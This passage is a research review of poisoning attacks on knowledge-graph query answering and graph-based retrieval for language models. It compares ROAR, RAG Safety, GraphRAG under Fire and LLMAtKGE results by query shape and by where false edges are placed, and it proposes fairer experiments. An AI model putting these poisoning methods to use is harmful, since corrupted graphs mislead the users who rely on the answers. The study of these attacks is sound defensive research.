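Adding branches to an intersection query makes a steering attack harder, because the wrong answer has to pass every branch. If it passes each of three branches independently with probability 0.3, it passes all three with probability 0.3³, or about 3%. The chain formula still applies to losing the right answer, since failing one branch is enough to exclude it. These figures assume strict intersection, so they apply less well to embedding models that average their branches.

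### More conditions and longer paths

In the 2021 preprint, Xi and colleagues broke down their threat-hunting results by the number of paths in the query and the length of the longest path. The table gives the rise in the MRR of the attacker's chosen answer after a steering attack that used only false edges. Before the attack, that MRR was 0.00 for every query shape.

| Paths in the query | Longest path: 1 hop | Longest path: 2 hops | Longest path: 3 hops |
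|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The nine figures average 0.53, which is the preprint's overall result for vulnerability queries, so the table seems to cover only those.

Queries with more conditions are harder to corrupt. Going from three paths to seven cuts the attacker's gain by half or slightly more in every column. Xi and colleagues explain that each path constrains the answer, so a disturbance around one anchor has less effect when there are many paths. The comparison is fairly clean because the graph, model, trigger and budget stay the same, and the unattacked system handled all nine query shapes about equally well, with an MRR between 0.52 and 0.60 for the correct answers.

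In the one-hop column, the gain falls by 0.07 for each extra path. If that trend held down to a single path, a 1p query would have a gain of 0.65, making a single link easier to steer than any intersection of one-hop paths in the table. Three data points are weak support for an extrapolation, but they are some evidence against the idea that complex queries are always more fragile.

Longer paths help the attacker, but almost all of the effect comes from the second hop, and the third adds at most 0.03. Xi and colleagues attribute the effect to approximation errors that accumulate along a path, making a long path less informative about the answer and letting the short trigger dominate. If so, we would expect the third hop to add more. The increase may be small because the labels record only a query's longest path, so a "three-hop" query may contain just one path of that length.

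Even under exact matching, longer paths can constrain an answer less because they can lead to more entities. On the regular graph used earlier, an anchor has 3 answers at one hop and 27 at three, so a three-hop condition rules out fewer candidates.

The lengthened paths aren't necessarily the ones under attack. For vulnerability queries, the default trigger is a single hop from Android OS, however long the other paths are. The table therefore shows that a short attacked path gains influence when the rest of the query is vague, but it doesn't show that a three-hop chain is easier to corrupt than a single link.

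False edges became less effective when Xi and colleagues lengthened the trigger. They compared triggers that start one hop from the vulnerability (Android OS), two hops away (the attack pattern "port scanning") and three hops away (an attack technique for discovering a system's users). They describe false edges alone as inefficient with the three-hop trigger, but the combined attack, which also alters the queries, still achieved an MRR of at least 0.39. In 2023, Xi and colleagues repeated the test with Google Chrome and two other anchors and again found a general decline. They suggest that the false edges sit around the anchor and lose influence with distance from it. Each trigger also starts from a different kind of entity, so distance may not be the only cause.

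In the preprint, query shape made almost no difference to the combined attack, which gained between 0.94 and 1.00 on every shape. The combined attack was weaker in the 2023 experiments, where Xi and colleagues found that it did worse as the number of paths grew and better as the longest path grew. False edges alone had shown the same pattern in 2021.

Disruption shows little of this pattern. In the preprint, adding false edges alone lowered the MRR of the correct answers by 0.31 to 0.42 across the nine shapes, with no steady trend by number of paths. The other metric, NDCG@5, scores how well the system orders its top five results. It fell by 0.24 to 0.40 for queries with three paths but by only 0.09 to 0.12 for those with seven. Extra conditions may therefore keep correct answers near the top of the list without keeping them in first place.

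### One extra hop

Mitigation queries are one hop longer than vulnerability queries, and treatment queries are one hop longer than diagnosis queries. The two query types in each pair share the same graph, type of system, budget and trigger anchor, so these pairs are the closest thing in either paper to a test of one extra hop. The table shows the change in MRR from false edges alone.

| Experiment | Steering gain, shorter query | Steering gain, longer query | Disruption loss, shorter query | Disruption loss, longer query |
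|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat hunting, 2021 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Threat hunting, 2023 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Medicine, 2023 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

In the 2023 steering attacks, the extra hop barely changed the gain in threat hunting but doubled it in medicine, whereas in 2021 it had cut the gain almost in half. Disruption attacks hurt the longer query more than the shorter one in threat hunting, but less in medicine.

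The comparisons are hard to interpret because the wrong answer being promoted changes along with the length of the query. In the medical case, the longer query's wrong answer, throat lozenges, had an MRR of 0.08 before the attack, while the shorter query's, cold, had 0.02. The longer query may therefore have been easier to manipulate partly because its wrong answer already ranked higher.

Xi and colleagues attribute the medical results to connectivity. On average, each treatment interacts with 16.2 diagnoses, while each mitigation interacts with 0.64 vulnerabilities. Having that many routes to each treatment would explain why treatment queries were easier to steer and harder to disrupt than diagnosis queries.

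The explanation works less well for threat hunting. Xi and colleagues say most mitigations have a one-to-one link with a vulnerability. If so, the extra hop should make little difference to either kind of attack. It made little difference to steering, but disruption cut starting MRR by 60% for mitigation queries and only 36% for vulnerability queries. The average of 0.64 also fits poorly with a one-to-one link, because it means that at least 36% of mitigations have no linked vulnerability.

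The preprint's graph fits the connectivity argument even worse. It has 125,943 edges between 18,587 vulnerabilities and 74,794 mitigations, or an average of about 1.7 vulnerabilities per mitigation. By that argument, the extra hop should have helped a steering attack at least as much there as in 2023, but it made the attack less effective.

The number of edges in the other direction, from vulnerabilities to mitigations, may matter more. In the 2021 graph, the average vulnerability leads to almost seven mitigations. If the attacker's chosen vulnerability was typical, a query steered exactly to it would still have about six answers besides the chosen mitigation. An answer placed at random among seven has an expected reciprocal rank of 0.37. This could explain why steering a query to a vulnerability was easier than steering it to a particular mitigation, but the preprint doesn't give the number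 of mitigations for the chosen vulnerability.

Comparing answers within one graph would test the explanation better than the published comparison, which also changes the model. Some treatments in the medical graph are presumably linked to two or three diagnoses and others to dozens. If connectivity is the cause, the well-connected treatments should be easier to promote as wrong answers and harder to displace as right ones.

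### The nearest experiment to link prediction

The preprint's drug study comes closest to an attack on single links, because the system predicts the relation between two given entities. False edges alone steered 10% of drug–disease pairs to the attacker's relation. For drug–gene pairs, the share rose only from 4% to 7%. Disruption lowered the share of correct first answers from 0.68 to 0.55 for diseases and from 0.74 to 0.59 for genes. Both drops are about a fifth, while MRR for vulnerability queries fell by about 60%.

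These results suggest that single links are much harder to corrupt than multi-hop queries, but several features of the study worked against the attacker. The drug graph has about 121 edges per entity, counting inverses, and the threat-hunting graph has about 9. The attacker's 400 false edges in the drug graph therefore equalled the edges of about three average entities, whereas the 100 in the threat-hunting graph equalled those of more than eleven.

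Xi and colleagues also attached the false edges to a category, nervous-system drugs, rather than to the individual drugs in the queries. They say this is why false edges had less effect than altered queries, which act on the drug directly. An attacker targeting one particular link could place false edges right beside it.

The scores aren't comparable either. A drug–disease query has ten possible relations, and the attack counts as a success only if the chosen relation comes first. Ranking the ten at random would put it first 10% of the time. In threat hunting, the system ranks entities in a graph of 200,000, and the attacker gets partial credit for second or third place.

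One result in the drug study agrees with the threat-hunting experiments, where queries with more conditions were harder to corrupt. The drug system makes its predictions with a graph neural network that uses entities up to two hops away, including the drug's known side effects and categories. Attacks weakened as the number of these properties grew, although the combined attack still worked on drugs with more than 2,000 of them.

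Xi and colleagues also ran their two baseline link-prediction attacks only on queries with several paths, so these attacks don't provide a comparison with single links either.

### Multi-hop queries with one missing link

A system may have to predict fewer edges than a query contains. For each answer, Gregucci and colleagues look at the reasoning tree, the edges that lead from the query's anchors to that answer. If an answer has several trees, they use the one with the fewest edges missing from the training graph. An answer is partial-inference if only some edges of that tree are missing, and full-inference if all of them are.

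Their example is a 2i1p query that asks which actors appeared in a film with New York City locations and a Blu-ray release. Kirsten Dunst is an answer through *Spider-Man 2*, and the training graph lacks only one of the three edges needed to reach her, so finding her amounts to link prediction. Andy Serkis is an answer through *King Kong*, but all three edges are missing.

Like Dunst, most answers in the standard FB15k-237 benchmark need just one predicted link. Their share ranges from 86.8% to 98.3%, depending on the type of complex query. The table lists these shares alongside the MRR on the rebuilt benchmark for QTO, which reads stored edges.

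| Type | Answers missing one edge, standard benchmark | Answers missing every edge, standard benchmark | QTO, one edge missing, rebuilt benchmark | QTO, every edge missing, rebuilt benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| 3p | 97.2% | 0.1% | 0.214 | 0.030 |
| 2i | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0.244 | 0.080 |
| 3i | 91.6% | 0.2% | 0.400 | 0.082 |
| 1p2i | 86.8% | 0.2% | 0.320 | 0.036 |
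| 2i1p | 96.7% | 0.1% | 0.235 | 0.090 |

QTO's overall MRR on 3i queries falls from 0.546 on the standard benchmark to 0.101 on the rebuilt one, with the same trained model. Much of the fall comes from the different mix of answers. The choice of queries also matters, since QTO scores 0.564 on the standard benchmark and 0.400 on the rebuilt one for 3i answers with one missing edge.

The number of missing edges also changes the effect a false edge can have. Suppose a system answers a 3i query by giving stored edges a score of 1 and multiplying the scores of the branches, as QTO does almost exactly. If each missing true edge gets a predicted score of 0.8, a right answer scores 0.8 when one edge is missing and 0.8³ = 0.512 when all three are.

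Suppose a wrong answer has predicted scores of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.1, for a product of 0.056. Injecting the third edge raises the product to 0.75 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.5625, which is higher than the full-inference answer's score but lower than the partial-inference answer's. The attack would appear to fail if it were tested only on partial-inference answers, and nearly all the answers in the standard benchmark are of that kind. In a 1p test query, by contrast, the only edge is always missing, so the right answer scores 0.8 and a single injected edge gives the wrong answer a score of 1.

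ROAR's breakdown by query shape may contain such a mixture. For the preprint, Xi and colleagues removed a random half of the facts behind the test queries. If each fact was equally likely to be removed, about one in eight queries with three one-hop paths lost every edge, compared with one in 128 of those with seven. Some of the protection that extra conditions provide could therefore come from edges the model saw in training. The preprint doesn't report results by number of missing edges.

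The standard benchmark also distributes its anchors unevenly. Gregucci and colleagues found that the United States is an anchor in 30.1% of its 3i queries on FB15k-237 but in only 0.7% of its 1p queries. An attack that shifted the vector for the United States would seem far more damaging to 3i queries than to 1p queries on average, even if query shape made no difference.

### Low accuracy and fragility

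Query-answering systems do very badly on full-inference answers, but that alone doesn't show that multi-hop queries are fragile. In *Counting Still Counts*, Brunink, Daza and colleagues (2025) compared five such systems with RELAX, their method that needs no training. RELAX drops the query's anchors and counts the paths that reach each candidate.

In one illustration of RELAX, the question is where Aaron Judge's baseball team is located, and the graph lacks both edges needed to answer it. RELAX ignores Judge and counts the paths from any player through any team to a location. The United States and Canada have five paths each, and Mexico has three. To break the tie, RELAX counts only edges with the last relation, and the United States beats Canada by 100 to 80. Any remaining ties go to the entity with more incoming edges of any kind.

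This crude method is competitive on long paths. For 3p queries in the rebuilt FB15k-237 benchmark, RELAX and ConE both had an MRR of 0.039, GNN-QE had 0.040, and QTO, UltraQuery and CQD scored between 0.024 and 0.037. On the NELL995 version, RELAX beat two of the five other systems. It mostly scored lower than the other systems on intersections. On 3i queries in FB15k-237, it scored 0.052, compared with 0.072 to 0.128 for the others.

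The top answers from RELAX and the learned systems overlapped little on complex queries. When Brunink and colleagues let an oracle choose the better of RELAX and QTO for each 3p query, the MRR on FB15k-237 rose from 0.038 for QTO alone to 0.056. The learned systems therefore aren't just counting paths, even where they score about the same as RELAX.

Models that are equally accurate aren't necessarily equally easy to corrupt. ConE and RELAX have the same MRR on those 3p queries, but different edges would corrupt them. In the baseball example, if an attacker adds a false edge placing a four-player team in Mexico, Mexico goes from three paths to seven and becomes the top answer for every player in the graph. A false edge from Judge to a team already in Mexico adds only one path and doesn't change the top answer. In an embedding model, that second edge would directly shift Judge's vector and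 might do more harm to a question about Judge than the first.

Low starting accuracy also distorts the usual measures of damage, because MRR depends mostly on the top of the ranking. QTO's MRR on full-inference 3p answers is 0.030, so a disruption attack could lower it by at most 0.030, and these queries would look almost immune.

The bias can be reversed in steering tests. If no answer scores far above the rest, a small change in scores may be enough to rank the attacker's answer first. A weak system could therefore look robust in a disruption test and fragile in a steering test, even if the false edges moved its vectors or scores equally far in both.

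### A fair comparison

A fair test would change only the shape of the query and keep the graph, the trained model and the number of false edges the same. It would also need pairs of queries with the same right and wrong answers. We can build these by replacing a named entity with a description of it, or by adding a condition that the right answer already meets. The examples here come from the toy graph, and the last column gives the number of insertions needed under exact matching.

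| Question | Type | Right answer | Attacker's answer | Insertion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What mitigates Mirai? | 1p | credential-reset | firmware-restore | 1 |
| What mitigates the malware that launches DDoS? | 2p | credential-reset | firmware-restore | 1 |
| What mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS? | 2i1p | credential-reset | firmware-restore | 1 |
| What launches DDoS? | 1p | Mirai | Miori | 1 |
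| What targets BusyBox and launches DDoS? | 2i | Mirai | Miori | 2 |

Comparing the first two questions isolates the effect of an extra hop, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of an extra condition. Researchers should separate results for wrong answers by how many false edges must be inserted to support them. Brickerbot, for example, would need only one in the 2i question.

The attacker should choose false edges separately for each query shape. Edges optimised for 2i1p queries might do badly on 1p queries only because the attacker never targeted them. The attacker should also be free to place edges anywhere in the graph, because ROAR's search stays near the trigger's anchors and so works less well when the answer is several hops away. Testing budgets of 1, 10 and 100 edges would show whether the shapes differ in how much damage a few edges do, or only in how much damage a large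 attack can do.

The right and wrong answers each need to start at similar ranks in the two queries being compared. For example, a pair of queries could count only if the right answer starts first in both and the wrong answer starts between 50th and 100th in both. The simplest result to report is then how often the wrong answer overtakes the right one. MRR and Hits@5 would still be useful for comparison with ROAR.

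Results for full-inference answers should be reported separately, but the standard benchmarks contain too few of these answers. Gregucci and colleagues sampled 30,000 answers for 3p queries in their rebuilt benchmark, 10,000 of them full-inference. But with an MRR of 0.030, QTO could rank at most about 300 of those 10,000 first before any perturbation. The test might therefore have to include correct answers that start lower, provided that the paired 1p answers do too.

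The same anchors should appear equally often in every query shape, and each attack should run on several retrained copies of the model, so that differences between shapes can be compared with the variation between runs. It would also help to test both an embedding model, such as Query2Box or ConE, and a system that reads stored edges, such as QTO. For QTO, differences between shapes probably depend mostly on how many edges are needed to complete a false path. Query2Box and ConE have no such rule, so the effect of an extra hop is much harder to predict.

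## Where in the graph a false edge does most harm

No published experiment has compared the damage that one false edge does at different places in a graph. The evidence on position comes from attacks that each favoured one kind of place, on different systems and with different measures of success. For exact matching, the reach calculation gives a partial answer. On a regular graph, a false edge creates the same number of false anchor-answer pairs at every hop, and only hubs make the hops differ. Learned systems require separate evidence because training or retrieval can weaken the effect of an edge more in one place than in another.

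### Next to an anchor

ROAR requires the first entity of every false edge to be one of the trigger's anchors or a neighbour of one. Xi and colleagues chose this rule to give the edges as much influence on the query as possible, and they did not test any other placement. Their results therefore show that false edges near an anchor can steer an embedding model, but not that they do the most harm there.

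The nearest thing to a test of distance is their comparison of trigger lengths, in which false edges generally did less as the trigger grew. The 2023 version used three anchors in the threat-hunting graph:

| Anchor | Hops to the vulnerability | Hops to the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, a product | 1 | 2 |
| An attack pattern | 2 | 3 |
| An attack technique | 3 | 4 |

The combined attack remained more effective than false edges alone, reaching at least 0.30 in MRR and 0.44 in Hits@5 when steering answers with the attack technique as anchor. When the aim was to disrupt mitigation queries, however, it did slightly worse than altered queries alone for the two longer triggers. Xi and colleagues suggest that ineffective false edges also worsen the choice of extra conditions, in which case badly placed edges can make the attack less effective than adding none.

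Longer triggers may be harder to attack by any means, so distance from the anchor may not fully explain the decline. Altered queries also became less effective with longer triggers, although they add no edges to the graph.

Under ROAR's placement rule, the length of the trigger also affects what an added edge can do. With a one-hop trigger, an edge from Google Chrome to the chosen vulnerability is both next to the anchor and at the last hop. With two hops, a neighbour of the anchor can still link directly to the chosen answer. With three or more, the last hop normally starts from an entity that the rule excludes. Some of the decline could therefore come from losing access to the last hop, and an attacker who could add edges there might not see that decline.

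### At the last hop

With exact matching, the last hop is a clear target because one false edge from any entity reached just before it adds a chosen wrong answer to the results. The attack in *RAG Safety* targets this hop in systems where a language model answers from facts retrieved from a graph. GPT-4 first proposes five plausible wrong answers to a question. A second language model, trained on the graph, predicts the chain of relations that leads to an answer. The attacker then attaches the wrong answers at the last hop of that chain.

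When the chain breaks off or has too few places to attach an edge, the attacker picks a random entity as a bridge and builds the whole route through it. For a two-hop question, the attacker adds one false edge from the named entity to the bridge and another from the bridge to the wrong answer. The attacker can add up to four edges per wrong answer, or 20 per question.

In one example, the question is which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. After the attack, the system retrieved six false routes. Five went through Chile and attached a wrong language at the last hop, and one gave Bachelet German nationality. The system then answered Italian, German and French as well as Spanish. It left out Dutch and Portuguese, which the attacker had attached to Chile in the same way, so a false last-hop edge does not guarantee that its answer appears.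 German was supported by both a last-hop edge and the nationality edge, so it is impossible to tell which one led to that answer.

The experiments compare this attack with 20 random edges attached to the entity named in the question. Each random edge copies one of that entity's true edges but replaces the entity at the other end. The table gives F1 as a percentage, which combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that are returned. RoG, GCR and SubgraphRAG are the systems under attack, and WebQSP and CWQ are sets of questions about Freebase.

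| System | Questions | Before | Random edges beside the named entity | Edges that complete a false route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | WebQSP | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| RoG | CWQ | 54.9 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| GCR | WebQSP | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| GCR | CWQ | 52.3 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| SubgraphRAG | WebQSP | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| SubgraphRAG | CWQ | 49.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |

WebQSP results do not establish that a false edge does far more harm at the last hop than at the anchor, because 65% of the questions have only one hop. For those questions, both kinds of edge start from the named entity, and they differ in where they lead and whether their relation fits the question. An edge beside the anchor does little harm if it completes no route to a plausible answer, as exact matching would also predict.

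Random edges cause 27% to 43% of the full attack's loss in F1 on CWQ, where most questions need two or more hops, compared with 5% to 13% on WebQSP. On a longer question, a random first-hop edge opens a new branch with further edges, so it has more chances to lead to something that looks like an answer. However, the two sets of questions also differ in difficulty, and the paper does not break the results down by number of hops or separate last-hop edges from bridge routes.

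### On a link that many questions share

An edge can do more harm if many questions depend on it. *GraphRAG under Fire* describes an attack that targets such edges in GraphRAG, a type of system in which a language model builds a graph from documents and uses it to answer questions. The attacker can only add text to the documents. For example, the answers to "how to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" and "how to detect the malware Stuxnet?" both depend on the fact that Stuxnet uses DLL injection, a way of running code inside another program. One false statement that Stuxnet uses a different technique can make both answers wrong.

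The attacker has a language model guess the steps behind each question, then repeatedly picks the link that the most remaining questions rely on. If four of six questions rely on one link and the other two rely on another, two false links cover all six. In the main experiments, each false link affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average, depending on the subject.

Questions can share a link at any hop. The Stuxnet link comes first in both questions. For three-hop questions, the paper describes chains that end with the same link and chains that share a middle link and diverge after it. The 87.8% success rate on 130 three-hop questions does not distinguish between these cases. It is close to the 89.2% in the main test on the same source, where most questions had two hops. Both rates count every wrong answer as a success, including any the system would have given without an attack.

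Much of that success depends on wording that a triple cannot express. The added text claims that Stuxnet stopped using DLL injection after a certain date and switched to the other technique. Leaving out the dates cut the success rate by 18 percentage points on average and by 33 on cybersecurity questions. A false edge added to an ordinary knowledge graph leaves the true one in place. Under exact matching, it would add wrong answers to all the questions that share the link, but it could remove a right answer only if the query contained negation.

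The same paper reports a rate of 57.6% for an older attack that links the subject of each question directly to a wrong answer. The attack that uses shared links has a higher rate, but it also adds supporting facts and a more convincing story, so position alone may not explain the difference.

ROAR shows the same advantage of sharing in a different form. Every target query contains the trigger, so all of them share its anchor, Google Chrome. Edges around Google Chrome are therefore close both to an anchor and to the one entity that all the target queries have in common. An experiment on queries with different anchors but the same intermediate entity would separate these two factors, and following ROAR's rule would then put the false edges in the wrong place.

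### At a hub

Hubs have the largest possible reach under exact matching, but other effects can make a false edge there more or less harmful. GraphRAG favours hubs because it chooses which relations to pass to the language model partly by how many connections their entities have. An isolated false entity may therefore never reach the model. Attackers can get around this by building a small hub of their own. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, adding three supporting relations around a false link raised the attack's success rate by roughly 40 to 60 percentage points over adding none, while going from five to ten added only about one point.

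In embedding models, a false edge should move a hub less than an obscure entity, because the hub's many true edges dilute the false one. But moving a hub slightly may affect far more queries than moving an obscure entity a lot. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, come closest, but only for link prediction. Their attacker wants to spoil the prediction of one true link and may add one false edge. The method starts with a stored edge that influences the target link and replaces one of its two entities. Candidates for the replacement lie within three hops of the target link's entities but are not their direct neighbours. Three measures of centrality rank them:

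- PageRank is high for an entity that a random walk through the graph visits often.
- Betweenness is high for an entity that lies on many of the shortest paths between others.
- Closeness is high for an entity with a short average distance to the rest of the graph.

The attacker pools the top candidates from each ranking, and a language model chooses one of them. In an example from WordNet, the target link connects "feverish" and "pyrexia" as related forms. PageRank alone gave "medicine", betweenness alone gave "set up", and closeness alone gave "information". With the three measures combined, the language model received a list of 15 other words and chose "unfitness". It explained that the word relates to being unwell but has a different adjective, "unfit", which should confuse the predictor.

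This table gives the MRR of the target links after the attack, so lower is better for the attacker. All these links ranked first before the attack, so their MRR started at 1.

| Link predictor | WN18RR, random edge | WN18RR, chosen edge | FB15k-237, random edge | FB15k-237, chosen edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ComplEx | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| ConvE | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
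| TransE | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

On WN18RR, a sparse graph drawn from WordNet, the chosen edges did somewhat more harm than random edges to three of the four predictors. On the denser FB15k-237, they did no more harm than random edges to DistMult and barely more to ComplEx. Random edges alone lowered MRR on FB15k-237 to between 0.66 and 0.74, a surprisingly large fall. Retraining probably explains part of it, because links that happened to rank first in one training run often slip a little in the next, whatever the attacker adds.

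To compare the three measures, Li and colleagues also ran the attack with only the top entity from each ranking. On WN18RR, all three gave similar results. They attribute this to inverse edges, which support the target links so strongly that few added entities can weaken them. The three rankings also seem to overlap substantially, although Li and colleagues write that they overlap little. Three lists of 30 entities would combine into 90 distinct names with no overlap and 30 if they were identical. The combined lists averaged about 46 names on one graph and 58 on the other. This overlap could also help explain why the results were similar.

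These results do not show that a false edge does more harm at a central entity than at an obscure one. Testing that would require comparing central entities with poorly connected ones that are equally far from the target and equally close to it in meaning. The random edges in the table differ from the chosen ones in connectivity, distance from the target and closeness to it in meaning.

### On a bridge between regions

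Betweenness measures how much an entity acts as a bridge, so the study by Li and colleagues is also the closest evidence on bridge positions. *RAG Safety* uses "bridge entity" differently, for an entity that the attacker picks at random to carry one false route and that need not connect separate parts of the graph.

The reach calculation suggests that a false edge between two regions of the graph could do unusual damage, because few of the anchor-answer pairs it creates would already be true. Suppose 20 anchors lead to one end of the edge, and the other end leads to five answers in a region the query could not reach before. All 100 pairs are then new false answers. The earlier edge between two hubs could create up to 10,000 pairs, but it would add only 50 false answers if the other 9,950 pairs were already true.

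In an embedding model, such an edge may also move an entity farther. In the rough averaging model used earlier, an entity moves ten times as far if the false edge would put it 60 units away instead of 6. Real training objectives may limit the influence of an edge that fits this badly, so the effect could be much smaller.

Betweenness, however, would be a poor guide to these edges, because it counts shortest paths regardless of their relations, while a query follows particular relations in a particular order. An entity that joins two regions through a "vendor" edge does not connect them for a query about mitigations. A more useful measure would count only the routes that users' queries can take, but the attacker would then need to know or guess those queries.

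### Whether a query's most important part is its weakest

Another approach is to ask which part of a query matters most to its answer. *CQD-SHAP* (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025) does this for CQD, the system that combines the scores of single links. For each part of a query, it either scores the links with the link predictor or looks them up in the stored graph. It then measures how this choice changes the rank of one answer.

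The paper's example is a 2i query for pianists who are also rock artists, and the answer in question is the musician Paul Weller. The graph records Weller as a rock artist but not as a pianist. The paper gives the first, second and fourth ranks below, and the third follows from the published Shapley values.

| Piano part | Rock part | Rank of Paul Weller |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up | Looked up | 56 |
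| Predicted | Looked up | 33 |
| Looked up | Predicted | 285 |
| Predicted | Predicted | 61 |

The Shapley value of a part is its average contribution over every order in which the parts could switch from lookup to prediction. With two parts there are only two orders. Predicting the piano part gains 56 − 33 = 23 places if the rock part is still looked up, and 285 − 61 = 224 places if it is already predicted. So

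piano part = (23 + 224) / 2 = +123.5

rock part = ((56 − 285) + (33 − 61)) / 2 = −128.5

The two values add up to −5, the difference between looking up everything and predicting everything. Prediction helps with the missing piano link but hurts with the rock link, which the graph already has.

Abbasi and Heindorf also compared parts by their place in the query. The table shows the change in MRR, in percentage points, when one part used lookup and all the others used prediction. A "first" part starts from an anchor, and a "last" part leads to the target.

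| Type | FB15k-237, first | FB15k-237, last | Rebuilt FB15k-237, first | Rebuilt FB15k-237, last | NELL995, first | NELL995, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p | −2.60 | −5.41 | −1.03 | −2.69 | −6.80 | −9.22 |
| 3p | −1.00 | −3.01 | −0.59 | −1.73 | −5.19 | −3.13 |
| 2i1p | −1.00 | −5.16 | −1.31 | −3.60 | −1.17 | −8.02 |
| 1p2i | +0.01 | −1.46 | −1.28 | −0.98 | −0.05 | −1.55 |

The last part mattered more in ten of the twelve comparisons. A likely reason is that lookup at the last hop gives almost no score to any answer without a stored edge there, whereas a gap earlier in the query often leaves another route open. The paper also tests choosing the part at random, which lets us roughly estimate the effect of the middle hop in 3p queries. By these estimates, the middle hop matters least of the three on all four benchmarks.

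These figures describe how much a system relies on prediction to find right answers. Abbasi and Heindorf did not insert false edges, so the figures do not measure the harm such edges cause, which could easily follow a different pattern. If a wrong entity already has a stored rock link but no piano link, a system that reads stored edges will rank it higher after the attacker adds the piano link. The edge the attacker needs depends on which conditions the wrong answer fails, not on which part of the query matters most for finding Paul Weller.

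Attribution can also give a low score to the hop whose edge is missing. Another query is for films distributed by subsidiaries of Time Warner, and the answer is *The Animatrix*. The graph lacks the first link, from Time Warner to Warner Home Video, yet the Shapley values are −166 for the first hop and +9,963 for the second. The graph lists 14 other subsidiaries that probably lie close to Warner Home Video in vector space. The predictor can link the film to them and reach the right answer through the wrong companies.

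Attribution might be more useful to an attacker if applied to wrong answers. In the piano example, CQD ranks Billy Joel first, which the benchmark counts as an error. The Shapley values are +219 for the piano part and +39 for the rock part, so predictions about pianists contributed most to his rank. Researchers could test whether such values predict damage by adding one false edge to each part of many queries and comparing the changes in rank with the Shapley values.

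### When position may not matter

All of this assumes that the system relies on the graph. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, found cases where that looks doubtful. They studied models that answer multiple-choice questions from text, with a graph of everyday facts as an extra input. After training each model on the original graph, they froze the model and altered every edge in the graph. The table gives one model's percentage accuracy on two sets of questions.

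| Graph given to the trained model | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8 | 56.9 |
| Relations swapped between edges | 67.0 | 53.4 |
| Edges redirected to other entities | 66.6 | 53.4 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| Relations replaced by a trained policy | 67.3 | 55.2 |
| No graph, separate model | 62.0 | 53.4 |

On OpenBookQA, deleting nearly the whole graph did not change the model's accuracy, and replacing its representation of the graph with zeros also left accuracy at 64.8%. In both cases the model still beat one trained without a graph, so the graph seems to have helped during training but hardly at all when the model answered. A false edge would therefore do little harm anywhere in the graph of such a system.

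On CommonsenseQA, however, the simple alterations wiped out the graph's benefit, bringing accuracy down to about the level of the model without a graph. Only the trained policy kept about half of that benefit, and Raman and colleagues had trained it to preserve accuracy while making the facts implausible. Its result therefore shows that a harmless alteration of every edge exists, but doesn't show that most alterations are harmless.

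The effect on recommender systems depended on how the graph was altered. On a music dataset, swapping relations did not change the score of the recommender RippleNet. Redirecting edges lowered it from 56.2 to 53.7, and deleting nearly all of them lowered it to 46.0, below the 50.8 of a system with no graph. RippleNet apparently depends on which entities are connected but not on how the connections are labeled.

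The systems that ROAR attacked get all their information about an entity from the graph. Raman and colleagues' findings are a stronger warning about language-model systems, which may have already learned the answer from text. If false edges in two positions both fail to change such a system's answers, it may be ignoring the graph. Deleting the relevant true edges first would show whether it is.

### The missing experiment: one edge, several positions

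The toy graph contains a question that would suit a direct comparison. The 3p question asks which malware shares a mitigation with whatever launches DDoS attacks, and the right answers are Mirai and Miori. One false edge at any of the three hops adds Brickerbot:

| Position | False edge | How the query reaches Brickerbot |
|---|---|---|
| First hop, at the anchor | DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot | Through Brickerbot's own mitigation, firmware-restore |
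| Middle hop | Mirai —mitigate-by→ firmware-restore | Through Mirai and firmware-restore |
| Last hop | Brickerbot —mitigate-by→ credential-reset | Through Mirai and credential-reset |

Under exact matching, each of the three edges gives this question the same answers. Researchers could look for similar sets of three edges on a full-sized graph and add each edge separately. The query, the wrong answer and the number of added edges would stay the same, so any difference in the wrong answer's rank would come from how the system treats the edge's position.

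The same design can test hubs and bridges. At each hop, the experiment would compare false edges that end at a well-connected entity with false edges of the same relation that end at an entity with few connections. It would also compare false edges that join entities already linked by many routes with those that join entities not linked by any.

An embedding model has to be retrained before a new edge can affect it, so only its design, settings and starting weights can stay fixed. Retraining without any false edges would show how much retraining alone changes ranks, which the FB15k-237 results suggest could be a lot. With 100 queries, three positions and five training runs each, testing every edge separately would take 1,500 runs. Adding the edges for 100 widely separated queries together would reduce this to 15, plus five runs without false edges. Grouping edges this way relies on ROAR's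 assumption that false edges have only local effects, so researchers should also test a few edges separately.

QTO doesn't need its predictor retrained, and it should give Brickerbot a score of 1 for each of the three edges, so the useful measurement is how many other queries each edge corrupts. For Query2Box, even the rank of the wrong answer is an open question, because a first-hop edge moves the anchor's embedding while a last-hop edge moves the answer's.

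## Whether an attacker could do this to a graph in use

In the ROAR experiments, Xi and colleagues put the false edges into the graph directly, gave the attacker a large part of the graph, and built the target system themselves. A real attacker would have to get false facts past the process that builds the graph, obtain a copy of the graph, and find a system that answers queries with embeddings. Planting one false fact is possible, since people have done it to Wikidata. Planting a hundred chosen ones around a single entity is harder, and there is little public evidence that suitable targets exist.

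### Openly edited graphs

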